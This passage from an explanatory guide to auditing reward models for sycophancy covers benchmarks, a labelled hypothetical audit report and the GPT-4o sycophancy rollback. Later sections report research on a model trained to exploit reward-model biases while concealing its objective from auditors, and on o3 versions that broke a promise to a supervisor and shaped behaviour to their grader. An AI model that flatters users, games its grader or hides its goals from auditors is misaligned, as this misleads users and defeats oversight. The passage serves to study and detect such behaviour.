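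New wording matters in step 5 because a correction may have changed the reward model's response to only one phrase. If the developer built the correction from remarks like "I think the answer is 5", the new test could use "Isn't it 5?", "My teacher got 5" or a worked solution that ends in 5. The user should be right in half of the cases.

Step 6 needs three versions of each policy: one before optimisation, one optimised with the original reward and one optimised with the corrected reward. The second makes it possible to separate the effect of the correction from that of training in general. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend reporting the scale of the scores before and after the correction, because the scale affects how strongly the policy is optimised.

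Best-of-N selection takes less compute than training but can miss rare exploits. If a policy produces an exploit once in 1,000 responses, a set of 64 samples contains one only about 6% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make that exploit common once the policy has sampled it. A developer planning a long training run should therefore not rely on best-of-N alone.

### What benchmark scores can support

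Published benchmarks can save some of this work, but the three most relevant ones score fixed responses, so they can't replace step 6.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In the first five, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The ties are questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones.

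None of the benchmark's six areas tests for sycophancy, and a high score doesn't rule out other biases. Skywork-V2-8B had the highest score, 84.1%, but Wang and colleagues found that it rewarded triple spaces and invented details. The areas are also small, which makes their scores less precise. The one on precise instructions has 160 prompts, so Skywork's score of 66.3% there has a margin of error of about 7 points.

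The benchmark predicts best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and the correlation between benchmark score and average performance was 0.87. The benchmark predicts the results of reinforcement learning less well. When they trained policies with 17 reward models using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, most reward models scoring between 49.8% and 68.5% produced similarly good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high. This is a practical reason to test more than one reference policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

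*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF training.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style outweighs correctness in a reward model's scores. It has short, detailed and Markdown versions of each right and wrong answer, and compares every right version with every wrong one. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, one reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct explanation that mentioned superposition, 4.47 to a copy that wrongly said "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, a leading reward model of 2024 was right only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

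RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, so it can't support a claim about sycophancy. A report should also give its easy and hard scores together, because the hard score alone can hide overcorrection.

JudgeBiasBench comes closest to a bias audit. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started with pairs that people had ranked. For biases of style and tone, including sycophancy, a language model added the feature to the worse response and removed it from the better one. The benchmark covers 12 biases, nine of which apply to reward models that score one response at a time. Its main measure is:

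bias sensitivity rate = (correct rankings that the edit makes wrong) / (all rankings that were correct before the edit)

Across the nine biases, the rate was 11.4% for Skywork-V2-8B and 23.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, a reward model from the Allen Institute. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal this twofold difference, since the two models scored 83.0% and 83.1% before the edits. For sycophancy alone, the rates were 13.7% and 19.8%.

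These rates include rankings that might have changed after any edit. For Skywork-V2-8B, the edits made 288 correct rankings wrong and 243 wrong rankings correct. The net loss of 45 rankings out of 3,004, or 1.5 percentage points, could be due to chance (p = 0.056). Adding harmless paraphrases, as Yang and colleagues did for question-answering models, would show how much of the 11.4% is due to bias.

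A corrected reward model can have a low sycophancy rate and still penalise honest agreement. The worse response in every pair is the sycophantic one, so a model that penalised all agreement would do very well. The category has only 295 pairs, so Skywork-V2-8B's rate of 13.7% has an interval of about 10% to 19%. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the edited pairs and dropped those where it disagreed with the original human ranking. This removes pairs that the edit spoiled, but if Gemini is sycophantic, it also removes some of the pairs most likely to expose the bias.

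### A specimen report

The report below is hypothetical. The reward model, the policies and all the numbers are invented.

- Reward model: Model H, version 1.3, with no other reward signals.
- Use: reinforcement learning for an assistant that answers factual questions in English, with β = 0.05.
- Target: a user's suggestion should not change which answer ranks first.
- Correction: retraining on pairs in which agreement with the user does not predict the better answer.
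- Limits: set before testing and applied to the unfavourable end of each 95% interval.

The first table gives the results on new questions with new wording. The first three rows use 1,000 questions whose answers both versions ranked correctly without a suggestion, and the fourth uses 400 whose answers both ranked wrongly.

| Test | Baseline | After correction | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
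| Ranks the user's wrong answer first | 24.0% | 11.0% (9.2–13.1%) | At most 15% | Pass |
| Ranks that wrong answer first after a neutral remark | 3.0% | 3.0% (2.1–4.3%) | None (control) | – |
| Keeps the correct answer first when the user suggests it | 98.0% | 97.0% (95.7–97.9%) | At least 95% | Pass |
| Switches to the correct answer when the user suggests it | 60.0% | 41.0% (36.3–45.9%) | None (side effect) | – |

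The residual bias, measured as the difference between a wrong suggestion and a neutral remark, is about 8 percentage points. The correction also reduced the typical spread of scores within a prompt from 2.0 to 1.6, so the developer lowered β to 0.04 to keep optimisation strength about the same.

The second table shows how two policies changed when the developer trained them with the corrected reward instead of the original one:

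| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with users' mistakes | −12 points (−16 to −8) | −6 points (−10 to −2) | No increase |
| Accuracy | 0 points (−2 to +2) | −5 points (−8 to −2) | Fall of 3 points |
| Stated confidence | +1 point (−1 to +3) | +5 points (+3 to +7) | Change of 4 points |
| Length | +3% (−2 to +8%) | −6% (−11 to −1%) | Change of 15% |

- Decision: do not use Model H to train Policy B, which became less accurate and more confident. Policy A may use it, up to the amount of training tested.
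- Search for unlisted biases: the search covered 12 topics and found three of four planted biases. It missed a planted bonus for adopting a user's wrong answer, so it provides little evidence about unlisted forms of sycophancy.
- Untested: flattery, personal advice, long conversations, other languages and longer training.

The side effect in the fourth row has no set limit because the stated target is for suggestions to have no influence. If the target gave well-informed users some influence, the fall from 60% to 41% could be a reason to stop.

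Even when every measured feature stays within its limit, Lamparth and colleagues would allow only the claim of "no substitution within the measured panel".

### How a sycophantic update reached ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

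The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using feedback and memory. Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's early assessment that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but may have contributed to sycophancy in combination. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the influence of OpenAI's primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

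A made-up calculation shows how this can happen without any change to the original reward model. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point from a response that endorses a user's mistake, and the thumbs signal adds 0.6. The combined effect depends on their weights:

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of thumbs signal | Combined effect of endorsing the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
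| 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.12 |

An audit of the primary reward model alone would give the same reassuring result in all three cases, so step 1 records every signal and its weight. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings and how much from the other changes.

Before the launch, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* in the newsletter *The Batch*. Their instructions covered tone and style but not sycophancy. OpenAI's offline evaluations didn't catch the problem, and users in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic, liked the new model. OpenAI launched it based on those results.

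Users may like a model because it is sycophantic, so the A/B tests were poor evidence against the testers' concern. An audit plan should therefore specify what evidence would justify overruling a warning. For sycophancy, that evidence could include the model's accuracy when the user is wrong, but not user approval. OpenAI later reached a similar conclusion about its process, which Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) summarises as testing problems of personality and behaviour like any other safety risk.

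### Auditing a policy that hides what it learned

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but a policy could exploit a reward model's biases in less obvious ways. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic built such a policy to test whether auditors could detect the exploitation. They trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal why it did so. The model also exploited the other five, which it had encountered only in the documents.

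Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, while the successful teams had more access, including to its weights or training data.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used the same documents, then had the model answer prompts and counted how many of the applicable biases each answer exploited. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers made the model exploit both the 46 biases covered in this stage and five they had held out. Finally, they trained it not to reveal its objective when questioned.

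Before the final stage, an automated interrogator could get the model to explain that it was exploiting reward-model biases. Afterwards, the model almost never confessed, even when the interrogator knew about the exploitation. Two less direct methods also failed: having the model write the user's next message and having it continue a third-person description of the assistant. In the original game, these had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

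The replication's activations were more informative. One sparse-autoencoder feature was active when the model read the invented documents, and also when it added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places or recommended a film. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and in ordinary text the feature is active mainly on chemistry and other technical subjects. They did not run a new auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have led an audit team to the objective.

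Asking a policy about its training is therefore an unreliable way to find a reward model's biases. Testing the reward model directly avoids this problem, since its scores don't depend on what the policy reports. The game also shows that a policy can exploit a bias without ever being rewarded for it, if it learns about the bias some other way.

### When a policy models its grader

Anthropic's researchers had deliberately taught their model about its reward model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reinforcement learning can make a model act on such information without anyone intending it. The paper calls a policy reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, whether that grader is a reward model, an evaluation or a monitor.

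A reward-seeking policy and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To separate them, the researchers put the two in conflict:

1. They fine-tune one copy of a policy on invented documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
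3. They give both copies the same tasks and calculate:

grader gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the other authority prefers it)

The documents must give the authorities conflicting preferences. In early trials, they described only one authority's preference, and models inferred that the others shared it, so a model that wrote code in the grader's preferred style might have been trying to please the user.

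The main experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
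|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader gap grew from 16 to 78 points. On neutral coding-style choices, the gap in the grader's favour also tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities changed much less.

Two checks suggest that the method measures what it should. The average gap was 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The team also trained one model to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

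The results come mostly from coding tasks with automatic graders, and from versions of o3 that OpenAI never released. Nobody has yet used the method to test for sycophancy. The documents may also have effects of their own. In the early version of o3, both sets made the model break fewer promises, probably because they made honesty more prominent.

If a policy is reward-seeking, a small residual bias could do more damage than its average size suggests. An ordinary policy learns to exploit a bias by producing biased responses in training and getting higher scores for them. If the reward model favours false agreement only on questions about tax law, and few training prompts concern tax law, an ordinary policy has little opportunity to learn to exploit the bias. But a reward-seeking policy that has inferred that its grader rewards agreement could agree falsely on any subject, including those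 where the reward model has no such bias.

Reward-seeking also weakens the evidence from step 6. A policy may correct users' mistakes during an audit because it believes the audit rewards correction, then behave differently when it believes otherwise. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is an unreliable test for this because models sometimes recognise the test and choose the answer they think the evaluators want. The research team's summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) recommends checking versions of a model throughout training. An auditor could adapt the study's method to sycophancy by creating one copy of the model that believes the grader rewards agreement while users want correction, and another that believes the reverse.

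### What developers disclose

Some developers now publish evidence of how their models respond to graders. Højmark and colleagues cite examples from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

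Outsiders can learn of a problem from these disclosures about policies, but not the size of any bias in the reward model, the effect of a correction or which features nobody tested. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update does discuss reward signals, but it appeared only after the update had failed. Most of the reward model measurements available to outsiders come from models that anyone can download and test, such as Skywork's and the Allen Institute's.

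A developer could allow an outside audit without releasing its reward model. For steps 3 to 5, the auditor only needs to submit responses and receive scores. Step 6 requires either a policy to train or enough scores for best-of-N selection. The auditor would also need to know which other signals the developer combines with the score, and with what weights.

Publishing detailed results could be risky because a public list of a real reward model's remaining biases could end up in the training data of later policies. Models in the auditing game learned about biases from documents, but nobody has shown that this happens with real audit reports. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping such reports out of its training data, or by publishing the size of each bias and giving the exact triggers only to auditors.
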